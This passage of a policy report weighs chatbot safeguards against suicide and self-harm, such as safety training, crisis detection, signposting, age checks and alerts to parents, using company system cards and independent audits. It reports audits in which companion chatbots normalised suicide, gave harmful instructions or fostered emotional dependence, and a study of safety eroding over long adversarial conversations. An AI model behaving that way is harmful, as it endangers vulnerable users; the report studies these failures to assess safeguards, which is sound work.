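HSE expressly rejects using the leading company's practice as the standard instead, and for good reason. That standard would avoid a race to the bottom, because competitors can't easily call a safeguard impossible when one company already runs it for hundreds of millions of users. But if any safeguard a company tried would immediately become mandatory for the whole industry, including itself, the company might stop experimenting or keep quiet about the results. It is also unclear which company is leading. Google's policy of stopping the conversation looks the most cautious to an engineer, but many clinicians see it as abandoning someone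 in a crisis.

Another weakness of both approaches is that they cannot require a safeguard that no company has adopted. On the evidence from February 2026, neither would require a provider to transfer a suicidal user directly to a trained person, even if that turned out to be cheap and to save many lives.

An assessor can reason from first principles by listing every safeguard that might reduce the risk, whoever suggested it, and applying the gross disproportion test to each. HSE prescribes this approach for new technology. The leading company's safeguards belong on the list too, and because they are already in operation, there is evidence of what they cost.

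The weakness of reasoning from first principles is that the provider usually does it. The provider's estimate of the risk could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and its staff have an interest in resolving doubts in favour of whatever costs less. Two providers could examine the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions, and small companies may have no one qualified to do the work.

Working from first principles is still the best of the three approaches, provided that the assessor does not start from nothing. The three safeguards that nearly everyone supports are a reasonable provisional minimum. Charities and clinicians with no stake in the companies' profits want them too, so the industry can't have set that minimum just to suit itself. A provider that lacked any of these safeguards would need to show that it had something at least as effective. Providers should not describe the three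 as recognised good practice, though, or assume that having them is enough. They would also have to consider every other safeguard in the table on its merits, including those that no competitor has adopted.

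## Judging safeguards in the chatbot's replies

Two of the three safeguards in that provisional minimum, refusing to encourage suicide and signposting, concern what the chatbot writes. A provider can improve the chatbot's replies by training the model, detecting signs of danger, keeping safeguards working through long conversations, and directing users to human help. Companies and researchers have tested all four methods, mostly on simulated users. The results are good evidence about replies but only indirect evidence about injuries and deaths.

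### Training and refusal

OpenAI begins with a guide to the replies it does and doesn't want from ChatGPT when a user shows signs of distress. Clinicians write ideal replies and rate the model's attempts, and the company trains the model to follow the guide. The trained model should refuse to describe self-harm methods but keep talking to the person.

In October 2025 OpenAI tested an updated version of its GPT-5 model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. An automated grader found that 91% of the replies complied with the guide, up from 77% for the version released in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that the same update scored 93.3% on a separate test of conversations involving an intent to self-harm, up from 87.4%, which roughly halved the failures.

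OpenAI picked conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. It estimated that non-compliant replies to real users had fallen by 65%, but did not publish the earlier rate.

Clinicians also rated replies to hard cases and found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older model. They agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. If every reply were either acceptable or not, and each clinician independently misjudged 15% of them, two clinicians would agree on about 75% (0.85² + 0.15²). Some of the real disagreement is probably about what a chatbot should do, such as whether it should keep talking. The 91% score therefore measures how often replies followed OpenAI's guide, and a particular clinician might approve of noticeably fewer replies.

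OpenAI has since moved on to harder tests, in which no single message reveals the danger. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains on these tests and better replies about self-harm to under-18s than the previous model gave. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests.

Anthropic's results show how much depends on the system prompt. According to *Protecting well being of users*, the company leaves the prompt out of its tests to see the model's underlying tendencies more clearly. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, also from September, gives results without the prompt and with the one used on Claude.ai, the company's own app.

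| Suicide and self-harm tests of Claude Fable 5.1 | Without a system prompt | On Claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replies to single risky messages | 99.3% | 100% |
| Refusals of harmless questions on the same subject | 0% | 0.45% |
| Simulated conversations with appropriate replies throughout | 60% (± 14 points) | 94% (± 7 points) |

The last row matters most because people in distress rarely send only one message. With the safeguards on Claude.ai, 6% of conversations went wrong instead of 40%, but the safeguards also led the model to refuse about one harmless question in 220. Customers who build apps on the model without adding their own safety instructions get the results in the first column. Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards.

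Anthropic's reviewers noticed that some of the model's replies discouraged self-harm and pointed to human support, but also implied that self-harm works as a way of coping or reinforced the user's fears about seeking help. The company partly solved the problem by changing the system prompt before launch.

A newer model can be worse than its predecessor at handling discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic reported some regressions of this kind in the earlier Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and dealt with most of them through the system prompt too. Fable 5.2 had already replaced Fable 5.1 by 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A provider that tests its chatbot once a year could be relying on results for a model it no longer runs.

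### An independent audit of companion chatbots

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight finished chatbot products through their public interfaces. Most of the team works for Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government regulator. A language model played six invented users, ranging from teenagers to an elderly widow, who were thinking about suicide or planning it. Each conversation lasted 20 turns, and the team kept 120 conversations per chatbot, or 960 in total. A second model, GPT-5.4, checked every reply for nine harmful behaviours, such as validating hopeless beliefs or displacing human contact.

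The table shows how many conversations contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour.

| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
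| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

With 120 conversations each, chance could explain the difference between the last two, or between the three Character.AI characters, but not the gap between the companion chatbots and the safest general-purpose ones. The worst results came when the simulated user was planning suicide. Of 240 such conversations with companion chatbots, 170 included a reply that glorified or normalised suicide, moved the user closer to acting, or gave harmful instructions.

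The exact percentages may be imprecise. Six experts reviewed the definitions of the harmful behaviours, but they did not check how GPT-5.4 applied them. Only two-thirds of the experts agreed with the definition of "substituting professional care", the behaviour that increased most between thinking and planning. Some flagged replies must also have been fairly mild, since even Claude Sonnet 5 had at least one in 46.7% of conversations. But the marking would have to be very inaccurate to account for the whole gap between 10% and 85%.

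Liao and colleagues also found that recognising a crisis does not make a chatbot safe. Grok recognised the user's risk in 85% of conversations and still behaved harmfully at least five times in 82.5% of them. Better detection would have done little for those users, because the problem was in the chatbot's replies.

### Detecting explicit and passive statements

When detection software scores a message or conversation above a threshold, the provider might display a helpline or pass the conversation to a safer model, as OpenAI does with some sensitive conversations.

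Passive ideation, a wish to be dead without a stated plan or intent, is harder to spot than an explicit statement of intent. Hanson describes pilot studies that found a "critical gap" between the two. In one test, a user wondered about death but not about how or when it would happen. The model treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

Newer models seem to have closed part of the gap. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Of these, 850 opened with a passive statement, such as a wish to go to sleep and never wake up. Across all 2,550, only eight chatbot replies failed to recommend outside help at the first opportunity. The passive statements came from clinicians, though, and were fairly clear. Someone who jokes about disappearing,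 or asks an odd question about life insurance, is much harder to identify, and no software can detect a crisis that the user never hints at.

False alarms become a problem when a provider applies detection to everyone. Two numbers describe the accuracy of detection software. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom it flags, and specificity is the share of everyone else whom it correctly leaves alone. With 15,000 of the example provider's 10 million weekly users at risk, 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would give these weekly totals:

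- True alerts: 15,000 × 0.90 = 13,500
- Missed users: 15,000 − 13,500 = 1,500
- False alerts: 9,985,000 × 0.01 = 99,850
- Share of alerts that are right: 13,500 ÷ 113,350 = about 12%

So software that sounds 99% accurate would be wrong about seven of every eight people it flagged. The reason is that people at risk are so rare. Specificity makes far more difference than sensitivity here:

| Specificity | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
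|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 13,500 | 99,850 | 12% |
| 99.9% | 13,500 | 9,985 | 57% |
| 99.99% | 13,500 | about 1,000 | 93% |

A provider can't simply choose the bottom row, because raising the threshold to avoid false alarms usually makes the software miss more people who are in danger.

An assessor should also ask whether a specificity figure applies to users or to messages. If the software judges each message separately with 99% specificity, a user who isn't at risk but sends 50 messages in a week has a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or almost 40%, chance of triggering at least one false alert. This assumes that the errors are independent, which they won't quite be. At that rate, the example provider would wrongly flag millions of people.

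A second check could improve accuracy with fairly little extra computation, because a larger model would reread only the flagged conversations, which come from about 1% of users. Suppose it rereads all 113,350 of them, correctly keeping 95% of the true alerts and dismissing 95% of the false ones. That leaves 12,825 true alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so 72% of the remaining alerts are correct. However, the second check would miss another 675 people, and the gain would be smaller if both models made the same mistakes, such as taking a novelist's scene for a confession.

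Whether 12% is good enough depends on what an alert does. If it only adds a helpline number to the reply, 99,850 false alerts a week are a small nuisance. Some of those helpline numbers will be warranted, because the 15,000 includes only explicit signs, so this calculation counts an alert for a person with passive ideation as false. If staff spent five minutes reading each flagged conversation, the work would take about 9,400 hours a week, or about 236 full-time employees, and they would mostly be reading the private conversations of people who were in no danger.

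### Long and repeated conversations

A chatbot's safeguards can weaken as a conversation goes on. Developers do much of their safety training on short exchanges, but a model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has already agreed with something it shouldn't have, it is more likely to do so again.

*Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) measured this in three models whose weights anyone can download. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. A safety classifier judged 85% to 100% of first replies to be safe, but only 38% to 61% of sixth replies and 15% to 44% of fifty-first replies. The share of safe replies did not recover even though the simulated user's messages generally became milder over time. This suggests that the decline was at least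 partly due to the accumulated conversation, not just the latest message.

Their two test requests concerned medical advice and weapons, not self-harm, and a suicidal person is not usually trying to defeat the safeguards. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is more relevant. It reports on 810 conversations of up to 10 turns between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression, psychosis and mania. Concerning behaviour by the chatbots increased as the conversations went on, most steeply for mania and psychosis and more gradually for depression.

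Risk was highest when replies that would normally be supportive reinforced the user's particular problem. For example, sympathy might comfort most people but confirm a depressed user's belief that nothing will ever improve. Software that checks one reply at a time would probably not flag any of these replies. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that intervening early in an escalation could reduce the behaviour, so a provider doesn't have to wait until a reply is plainly dangerous.

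This audit's simulated users had instructions to provoke failures, so part of the increase may reflect growing pressure from them. The nine chatbots, which included GPT-4o and GPT-5, are now old, and newer versions generally did better, except for Grok. The 27 clinicians who rated some of the exchanges agreed with one another only modestly, with a correlation of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement. The automated judge's correlation with them was 0.49, so its ratings were only about as reliable as another clinician's.

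Danger can also build up across separate conversations. A user might disclose suicidal thoughts on Monday and on Thursday ask a question that seems harmless without that context. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a safeguard for this, announced in May. A specially trained model writes a "safety summary", a short factual note about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps the note for a limited time and uses it only when relevant to a serious safety concern. It may then calm the situation, withhold details or suggest a safer alternative.

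OpenAI says its May updates, which also included further training, improved safe-response performance on suicide and self-harm by 50% within long conversations. Across separate conversations, the gain on GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, was 39%. It did not give the scores before or after, and without a baseline "50%" could describe very different results:

| What "improved by 50%" could mean | Safe replies before | Safe replies after |
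|---|---|---|
| Half as many again, from a low start | 20% | 30% |
| Half as many again, from a higher start | 60% | 90% |
| 50 percentage points more | 45% | 95% |
| Half as many failures | 90% | 95% |

In the first row, the chatbot still fails in 70% of the test cases, and in the last it fails in 5%. An assessor who needs to know the residual risk can't tell which figure is closer to the actual risk.

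If OpenAI means that the share of safe replies rose by half, which is the most natural reading, that share can't have exceeded 67% under the old system, because 1.5 × 67% is already 100%. At least a third of the old system's replies in those tests were therefore unsafe. The same reasoning puts its score across separate conversations at no more than 72%. Yet in October 2025 the company had reported over 95% reliability in long conversations. Both claims can be true because the tests were different, but a provider should hesitate to treat a high score on one set of long conversations as proof that it has solved the problem.

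The summaries seem to do little harm to ordinary replies, since people in OpenAI's tests had no meaningful preference between those written with and without them. OpenAI rated the summaries 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. If a summary wrongly describes someone as suicidal, it could affect the replies they get for as long as the provider keeps it. Even a correct summary is sensitive health information.

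### Signposting and what happens when a user says no

The chatbots tested by Nepal and colleagues were most alike in how they first signposted outside help and least alike in how they did so afterwards. All 17 recommended outside help, and nearly every first recommendation named a specific resource, such as a crisis line. The simulated user then declined, with a line such as "No thanks, I'd rather keep talking to you", and did so again each time the chatbot repeated its recommendation, up to ten times.

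Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always dropped the recommendation after the first refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always repeated it through all ten. Eight of the 17 chatbots dropped it after one refusal in at least half of their conversations. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner, and the average for OpenAI's models fell by about half, but the researchers could not tell why.

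In one conversation, Claude Opus 5 gave the user crisis line numbers. When the user preferred to keep talking, it replied, "I'm here, and I'm not going anywhere." It then asked about the user's safety but did not mention other help again. The reply is kind, and clinicians who want chatbots to stay with a person in crisis might approve of it. But chatbots that stopped recommending help sooner were also more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support, which could encourage the dependence alleged in several lawsuits.

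Repeating the same advice isn't obviously better. After the user changed the subject, Gemini 3.7 Flash asked about the user's safety in only 0.7% of its replies, while GPT-5.6 Luna, which was almost as persistent, asked in 90.7%. Courses that teach the public to help a suicidal person recommend finding out what is stopping that person from seeking help. The chatbots asked about such obstacles in only 173 (2%) of the 8,818 replies that urged the user to seek help after a refusal.

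The team tested the models without system prompts or the other safeguards of a finished app. On Claude.ai, for example, a crisis banner might appear regardless of what the model writes. A real user might also explain a refusal or change their mind, but the scripted user did neither.

Companion chatbots did much worse at the first step. Liao and colleagues put coverage of crisis referrals at 5.4% for companion chatbots and 82.9% for general-purpose chatbots. The audit examined the chatbots' own replies, so it may have missed helpline messages that an app displays separately.

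It is much less clear whether signposting leads people to contact anyone. Nepal and colleagues cite research showing that only a minority of people call when a search engine shows them a crisis line, and that many patients miss follow-up care after emergency treatment for a suicidal crisis. Programmes that encourage people to seek help have improved attitudes to seeking help but not, on average, behaviour, and people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek it. If ChatGPT urged Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times, as OpenAI says, the number of referrals is a very poor measure of protection.

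### From better replies to fewer deaths

None of these tests recorded what happened to users afterwards, so an assessor has to make an assumption to estimate how many lives better replies would save. The simplest is that deaths fall in proportion to bad replies. On that assumption, if the example provider matched OpenAI's estimated 65% reduction in bad replies, it would prevent about 0.1 to 10 of the 0.15 to 15 extra deaths a year.

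The true effect could be well below that, because OpenAI counts any reply that doesn't fully comply with its guide. If training mostly corrects replies that forgot to mention a helpline, and leaves the rare ones that encourage suicide, the 65% reduction will prevent very few deaths. Better replies may also make users more attached to the chatbot. But if training works best on the worst replies, the proportional estimate is too low.

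Most of these safeguards cost little enough to be justified without proof that they save lives. The judgements below apply to a general-purpose or companion chatbot with a large public audience.

| Safeguard | Evidence of better replies | Evidence of fewer injuries or deaths | Could a provider omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training and a safety system prompt | Strong | None directly, but likely | No |
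| Detecting explicit statements | Strong | Depends on the response | No |
| Separate software for passive ideation | Mixed | None | Perhaps, if the model itself responds well |
| Protection in long and repeated conversations | Moderate, mostly without baselines | None directly, but plausible | Not if it offers long chats or memory |
| Signposting at the first disclosure | Strong | Weak | No |
| Following up after a refusal | Little | None | Not the cheapest forms |

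The case for training is the strongest because it acts on the hazard at source. A small firm that rents its model can't retrain it, but it can choose a model with good results and write a system prompt, which costs almost nothing compared with building the app. Companion chatbot companies can suspend a character's role in conversations where a user is planning suicide without changing the rest of the product. They might object that customers don't want a character who breaks off to discuss a crisis. That would be a reasonable argument against making every character sound like a counsellor, but it is a poor reason to keep a character in role while a user plans suicide.

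A provider's response to detected risk should be proportionate to the accuracy of the detection. At 12% accuracy, a provider can justify a more careful reply and a helpline number, but little that would intrude on the user. It is harder to insist on separate software for detecting passive ideation, because the model already processes every message and may respond just as well without it. A provider that relies on the model alone should test it on vague remarks as well as clear ones.

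There is less evidence on long conversations, but several of the deaths blamed on chatbots followed them. A chatbot that stores details such as a user's hobbies for months already has most of the technology needed for a safety summary, so its provider would struggle to justify not keeping a record that the user disclosed suicidal thoughts last week. Privacy is a good reason to keep such records briefly and use them rarely. A provider that doesn't want to keep any could reduce the risk by limiting the length of conversations instead.

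No provider could defend leaving out a referral to a crisis line, because including one costs almost nothing and helps at least a few people. It is less clear what the chatbot should do when a user refuses to call, but asking what puts them off costs just as little. To test whether asking helps, a provider could randomly split its 15,000 at-risk users into two halves, giving both the usual helpline message but adding the question for only one. If 5% of users tapped the link to the crisis line without the question and 6% did with it, about a week of data would be enough to distinguish the difference from chance. Users who tap the link may not reach anyone, so the provider would also need the crisis line to count how many from each group got through.

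## Judging age limits, alerts to other people and limits on use

Other safeguards change who may use the chatbot, for how long, or who else learns that a user is in danger, rather than how the chatbot replies. They may protect people whom better replies would not, such as a teenager who needs an adult with them. They also intrude more, because an age check affects every user and an alert passes on something the user may have told nobody else. Few researchers have tested these safeguards on chatbots, so an assessor has to use evidence from hospitals, crisis lines and other parts of suicide prevention.

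### Working out who is a child

Asking for a date of birth costs almost nothing, but a 14-year-old can enter a false one. A provider that wants more certainty can predict age from the user's behaviour or verify it with a face scan or an identity document.

OpenAI began predicting ages in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), its model uses how long an account has existed, when the user is active, how they use ChatGPT over time and the age they gave. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they discuss. ChatGPT applies its teenage settings if the model estimates that a user may be under 18 or if the estimate is uncertain. An adult wrongly given these settings can send a selfie or an identity document to Persona, an outside company. Persona deletes it within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or an age estimate.

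OpenAI's descriptions of the system give no error rate. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, relying on Wall Street Journal reporting, says the system at times classed about 12% of minors as adults. At that rate, about 12 million of the roughly 100 million under-18s who use it each week would be on adult settings. The system also classes some adults as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in teen mode who consider having to prove their age an invasion of privacy.

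Suppose that a tenth of the example provider's 10 million users are under 18, and that its age prediction misses 12% of them and misjudges 5% of adults. (The 5% is made up.) The weekly totals would be:

- Minors on teenage settings: 1,000,000 × 0.88 = 880,000
- Minors on adult settings: 1,000,000 × 0.12 = 120,000
- Adults on teenage settings: 9,000,000 × 0.05 = 450,000

About a third of the accounts on teenage settings would belong to adults.

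Checking identity documents is more accurate than scanning faces, but not everyone has a document, and thieves target collections of them. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers who attacked a contractor may have obtained photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents. Face scans are easier, but when the US standards agency NIST tested age-estimation software in 2024, even the best was wrong by about three years on average, so it can't reliably tell a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

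These errors matter less if the adult version is also safe. A suicidal 17-year-old on adult settings loses little protection if adults get the same refusals and crisis referrals. Accuracy becomes critical when a provider uses the age check to keep children away from something it knows is bad for them.

### What happens when a chatbot knows the user is a teenager

OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes the separate version of ChatGPT that the company launched for teenagers in August. This version reminds them to take breaks and repeatedly identifies itself as AI. It should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

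*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested what instructions like these achieve. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about users aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager in conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 chatbots. The researchers ran the scenarios once without a system prompt and once with a prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to put the teenager's safety first, encourage support from trusted people and avoid romance and dependence. A second model marked the 32,555 conversations against 22 safety criteria.

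| Failure rate | Without the teenage prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Crossing romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| Helping with substance misuse | 56% | 22% |
| Missing indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |
| Responding badly to self-harm | about 75% | about 75% |

The prompt helped every chatbot, but not with the two problems most closely linked to death or injury. It seems good at stopping behaviour it names, such as romance, but poor at helping a chatbot notice what a teenager is hinting at. On emotional dependence, many replies improved only from failing the criterion to partly meeting it.

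The conversations also branched, so that the same teenager accepted an offer of outside help in one version and declined it in another. Declining raised the failure rate on emotional dependence by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt, but by 1.6 points with it. This may be the prompt's most valuable effect, because teenagers who are reluctant to accept outside help are the users most likely to rely on the chatbot instead.

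Some chatbots save the reasoning they produce before they reply, which may help explain the remaining failures. Replies failed 66% of the time when the reasoning missed a risk, 58% when it identified the risk but left out steps the situation called for, and 14% when it included them all. A system prompt that lists those steps might therefore work better than one that mainly gives the user's age. But harder cases may also be harder to plan for, which could explain some of the difference.

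The absolute failure rates are probably higher than a teenager would see in a single conversation, because a chatbot failed a criterion if it failed in any branch of the scenario. The tests also bypassed the companies' finished apps, and no teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers were realistic. The comparison between the two columns is more reliable because only the prompt changed.

### Keeping minors out of companion chat

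Character.AI went further than any setting for teenagers by banning under-18s from open-ended chat. It first limited them to two hours a day, then ended their access by late November 2025, but still let them use features such as making stories and videos. The company estimated ages with its own model and used Persona for further checks. Its chief executive said fewer than 10% of its users were minors.

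No study appears to have measured what happened to those teenagers. Presumably some spent more time with friends, some lied about their age, and some moved to another companion chatbot with weaker safeguards. The case for a ban rests instead on how badly companion characters responded to simulated suicidal users in the Singapore-led audit described earlier. Biometric Update's *Calls for chatbot age assurance increase as allegations of self-harm, psychosis grow* reported in November 2025 that a US Senate bill would require age checks for chatbots and that Canada was considering the same.

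A lonely teenager may suffer a real loss when a company removes a character they talk to every night. That is a reason to withdraw the character gradually, as Character.AI partly did, but a weaker reason to let the teenager keep talking to a character that might encourage suicide.

### Alerts to parents and trusted contacts

OpenAI has offered parental alerts since September 2025 and alerts to an adult's chosen contact since May 2026. Software flags a conversation, and trained reviewers decide whether to send a notice. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* says that parents learn of a possible serious self-harm concern and receive links to support, but can't read the conversations. Its *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a similarly brief notice. ChatGPT first warns the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person.

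| Who is told | Trigger | Speed | Use so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked parent | Signs of acute distress, confirmed by reviewers | No stated target | No published total |
| Trusted contact | A serious self-harm concern, confirmed by reviewers | Review usually meant to take under an hour | "Good adoption", without numbers |
| Police | Mainly threats to other people | No stated target | Over 200 referrals from July to September 2026, without a breakdown |

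Both kinds of self-harm alert work only if two people have agreed to them in advance. A teenager must accept the link to a parent and can remove it at any time, although the parent is then notified. Common Sense Media, an American children's media charity, argues in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* that parental controls fail most families because people don't understand or adopt them. Snapchat's figures give a rough idea of take-up. Its chief executive told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 of its 20 million American teenage users, or 2%, had linked their accounts to a parent. If 2% of the example provider's 15,000 at-risk users had linked to somebody, the provider could send alerts about 300 of them.

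The trusted contact feature is also easy to overlook. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), a producer opened a new account and saw no mention of it. When she asked about it by voice, ChatGPT suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature didn't yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a distressed user who is typing. Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher, told NPR that ideally everyone would be offered the feature before any emergency.

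Alerts can fail on linked accounts too. Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for Teens in the summer of 2026 and rated it an unacceptable risk, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*. The test triggered two parent alerts across 450 prompts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), which also reports that OpenAI disputed the findings. These numbers don't give a failure rate, because many of the prompts may not have called for an alert and some of the test accounts had no linked parent, as Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* explains. A provider could get a much more useful figure by scripting crises that clearly deserve an alert, sending them from linked accounts, and recording how many alerts arrive and how long they take.

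Even a working alert can come too late. In a 2009 Austrian study of 82 people who had attempted suicide, nearly half said they made the attempt within ten minutes of first thinking of it in that episode. A review that takes an hour is too slow for them, but it may be quick enough for someone whose crisis builds over days, as several of the lawsuits allege happened. OpenAI may also struggle to meet its own target. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that could not keep up with the disturbing messages it had to review.

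The best evidence that telling a chosen adult can save lives comes from an American trial with 448 suicidal teenagers in hospital. Half of them named adults they trusted, and the researchers trained those adults and telephoned them every week for three months. Cheryl King and colleagues reported in 2019 that, 11 to 14 years later, two of the teenagers in that group had died from any cause, compared with 13 of the others. The numbers are small, and the original trial had found only modest short-term benefits. Like the trial, a chatbot alert involves somebody who cares about the user, but a text message with a link to advice is a much weaker intervention than three months of coaching.

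### When an alert does harm

An alert discloses private health information, and a stranger has to read the conversation before OpenAI sends one. Consent answers much of this privacy objection when an adult has chosen the contact and can remove them, but less of it when a teenager accepted a link because a parent insisted.

The parent may also be the reason the teenager wants to die. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) says it is better to risk sending a parent a false alarm than to stay silent. That is sensible for most families, but it doesn't explain what reviewers should do if the teenager has described abuse at home. Leaving the transcript out of the alert reduces the danger, but an abusive parent could still demand to see the phone. A provider could tell reviewers to withhold an alert where there are signs of abuse, and let teenagers name an aunt or a teacher instead. The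 teenagers in King's trial chose their own adults, whereas ChatGPT lets a teenager link to only one parent or guardian.

Alerts to other people may make some users less willing to tell a chatbot about self-harm. Mock and colleagues cite research showing that adolescents often fear that telling a professional about self-harm will lead to a call to their parents. Nobody appears to have measured this effect for chatbots. In a 2002 survey of 950 girls at family planning clinics in Wisconsin, 59% said they would stop or delay at least some care if the clinic had to tell their parents that they wanted contraceptives. People don't always do what they say they would, and seeking contraception differs from disclosing self-harm, but the figure is large enough to be a concern.

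Alerts that users choose limit this harm, because a teenager with no linked parent has no parental alert to avoid. But they also miss people who tell no other person. The woman in Chatterjee's report, who confided only in ChatGPT, might well never have named a contact. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide often believe they are a burden on others, and she doubts that a chatbot can talk them out of it. More encouragingly, Ursula Whiteside reported that focus group participants who had lived through such crises wanted to choose a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly.

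### Calling the emergency services

In September 2025 OpenAI was still not referring self-harm cases to the police, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. Later that month it said it was working out when to contact emergency services, for example if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it couldn't reach a parent. The number of police referrals in the table above comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). OpenAI didn't say whether any of those referrals concerned suicide.

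A large platform can technically alert emergency services to users who may be at risk. Facebook began scanning posts for signs of suicide in 2017 and said a year later that it had helped emergency workers reach about 3,500 people. It published no outcomes, so nobody outside the company knows how many of them were in danger or how many had police come to their door because of a false alarm. Facebook excluded the European Union because of privacy law.

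Chatbot providers often don't know where a user is, and an unexpected visit from armed police can itself be dangerous. Crisis lines that do send emergency help usually try everything else first. America's 988 line says that it sends emergency help in fewer than 2% of its contacts. This practice supports a narrow rule for chatbot providers, under which trained staff call for emergency help only if someone appears to be in immediate danger and nothing less drastic would work.

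### Transferring the user to a counsellor

With a direct transfer, a user who agrees could tap once and reach a trained person in the same window, without dialing a number or explaining everything again. No company seemed to offer this in early 2026.

Reasonable evidence supports crisis lines. A 2007 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues found that 1,085 suicidal callers to American lines became less suicidal during the call. When the researchers reached 380 of them again, on average about two weeks later, their hopelessness and emotional pain had continued to fall. About 3% of them had attempted suicide since the call. The study had no comparison group, and callers who were doing badly may have been harder to reach. In a later study, Gould's team randomised the order in which 17 crisis centres received extra training, and callers to trained counsellors ended their calls less depressed and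 less suicidal. The counsellor's skill therefore seems to matter, but neither study shows that crisis lines prevent deaths.

A transfer would probably help more people than a phone number, because it removes the step at which most of them give up. The main obstacle is capacity. If 10% of the example provider's at-risk users accepted a transfer and each conversation took 20 minutes, counsellors would spend 500 hours a week on 1,500 conversations. At the same rate, ChatGPT would send 120,000 people a week to crisis lines around the world. By comparison, the 988 line handled very roughly 150,000 contacts a week in 2025. Unless the companies pay for more counsellors, some of those people would join a queue, possibly ahead of callers in greater danger.

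### Break reminders and screening

Break reminders are the mildest limit on use. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to show one at least every three hours to users they know are minors. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that after a study of heavy users was published in March 2025, OpenAI safety researchers suggested nudging people to take breaks. Some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company didn't act on the idea until months later.

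The nearest evidence on reminders to stop comes from gambling research. Michael Auer and colleagues found in 2014 that a pop-up message after 1,000 consecutive plays on an online slot machine made gamblers nine times as likely to stop at that point, but the great majority carried on. A reminder might prompt a slightly tired user to go to bed, but it seems unlikely to do much for somebody who feels that the chatbot is their only friend.

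A provider could ask new users about suicidal thoughts and turn away or restrict those who report them. A 2017 study by Ivan Miller and colleagues of 1,376 suicidal patients in eight American emergency departments suggests that screening alone is not enough. Under usual care, 22.9% of patients attempted suicide within a year, compared with 21.5% after the departments introduced universal screening, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The figure fell to 18.3% when the departments added safety planning and follow-up calls.

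A safety plan is a short personal list of warning signs, ways to cope, people to contact and steps to make the surroundings safer. In a 2018 study, Barbara Stanley and colleagues followed 1,640 patients at American veterans' hospitals for six months. Suicidal behaviour occurred in 3% of those who made a plan and received follow-up calls, and in 5% of those who had usual care. A chatbot could help a user write such a plan and bring it up again the next day. But clinicians ran the programme, and the study can't separate the effect of the plan from that of the calls, so a provider should treat a chatbot version as promising and test it.

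Turning people away at the start is harder to defend. Users would soon learn to answer "no", and those who truthfully answered "yes" would lose access.

### Should a chatbot hang up?

OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to share Google's policy of stopping conversations about suicide. OpenAI plans to let ChatGPT end some conversations that fixate on violence, but Bot Mutiny describes no such plan for self-harm. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end abusive conversations, but told them not to do so if a user might be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others.

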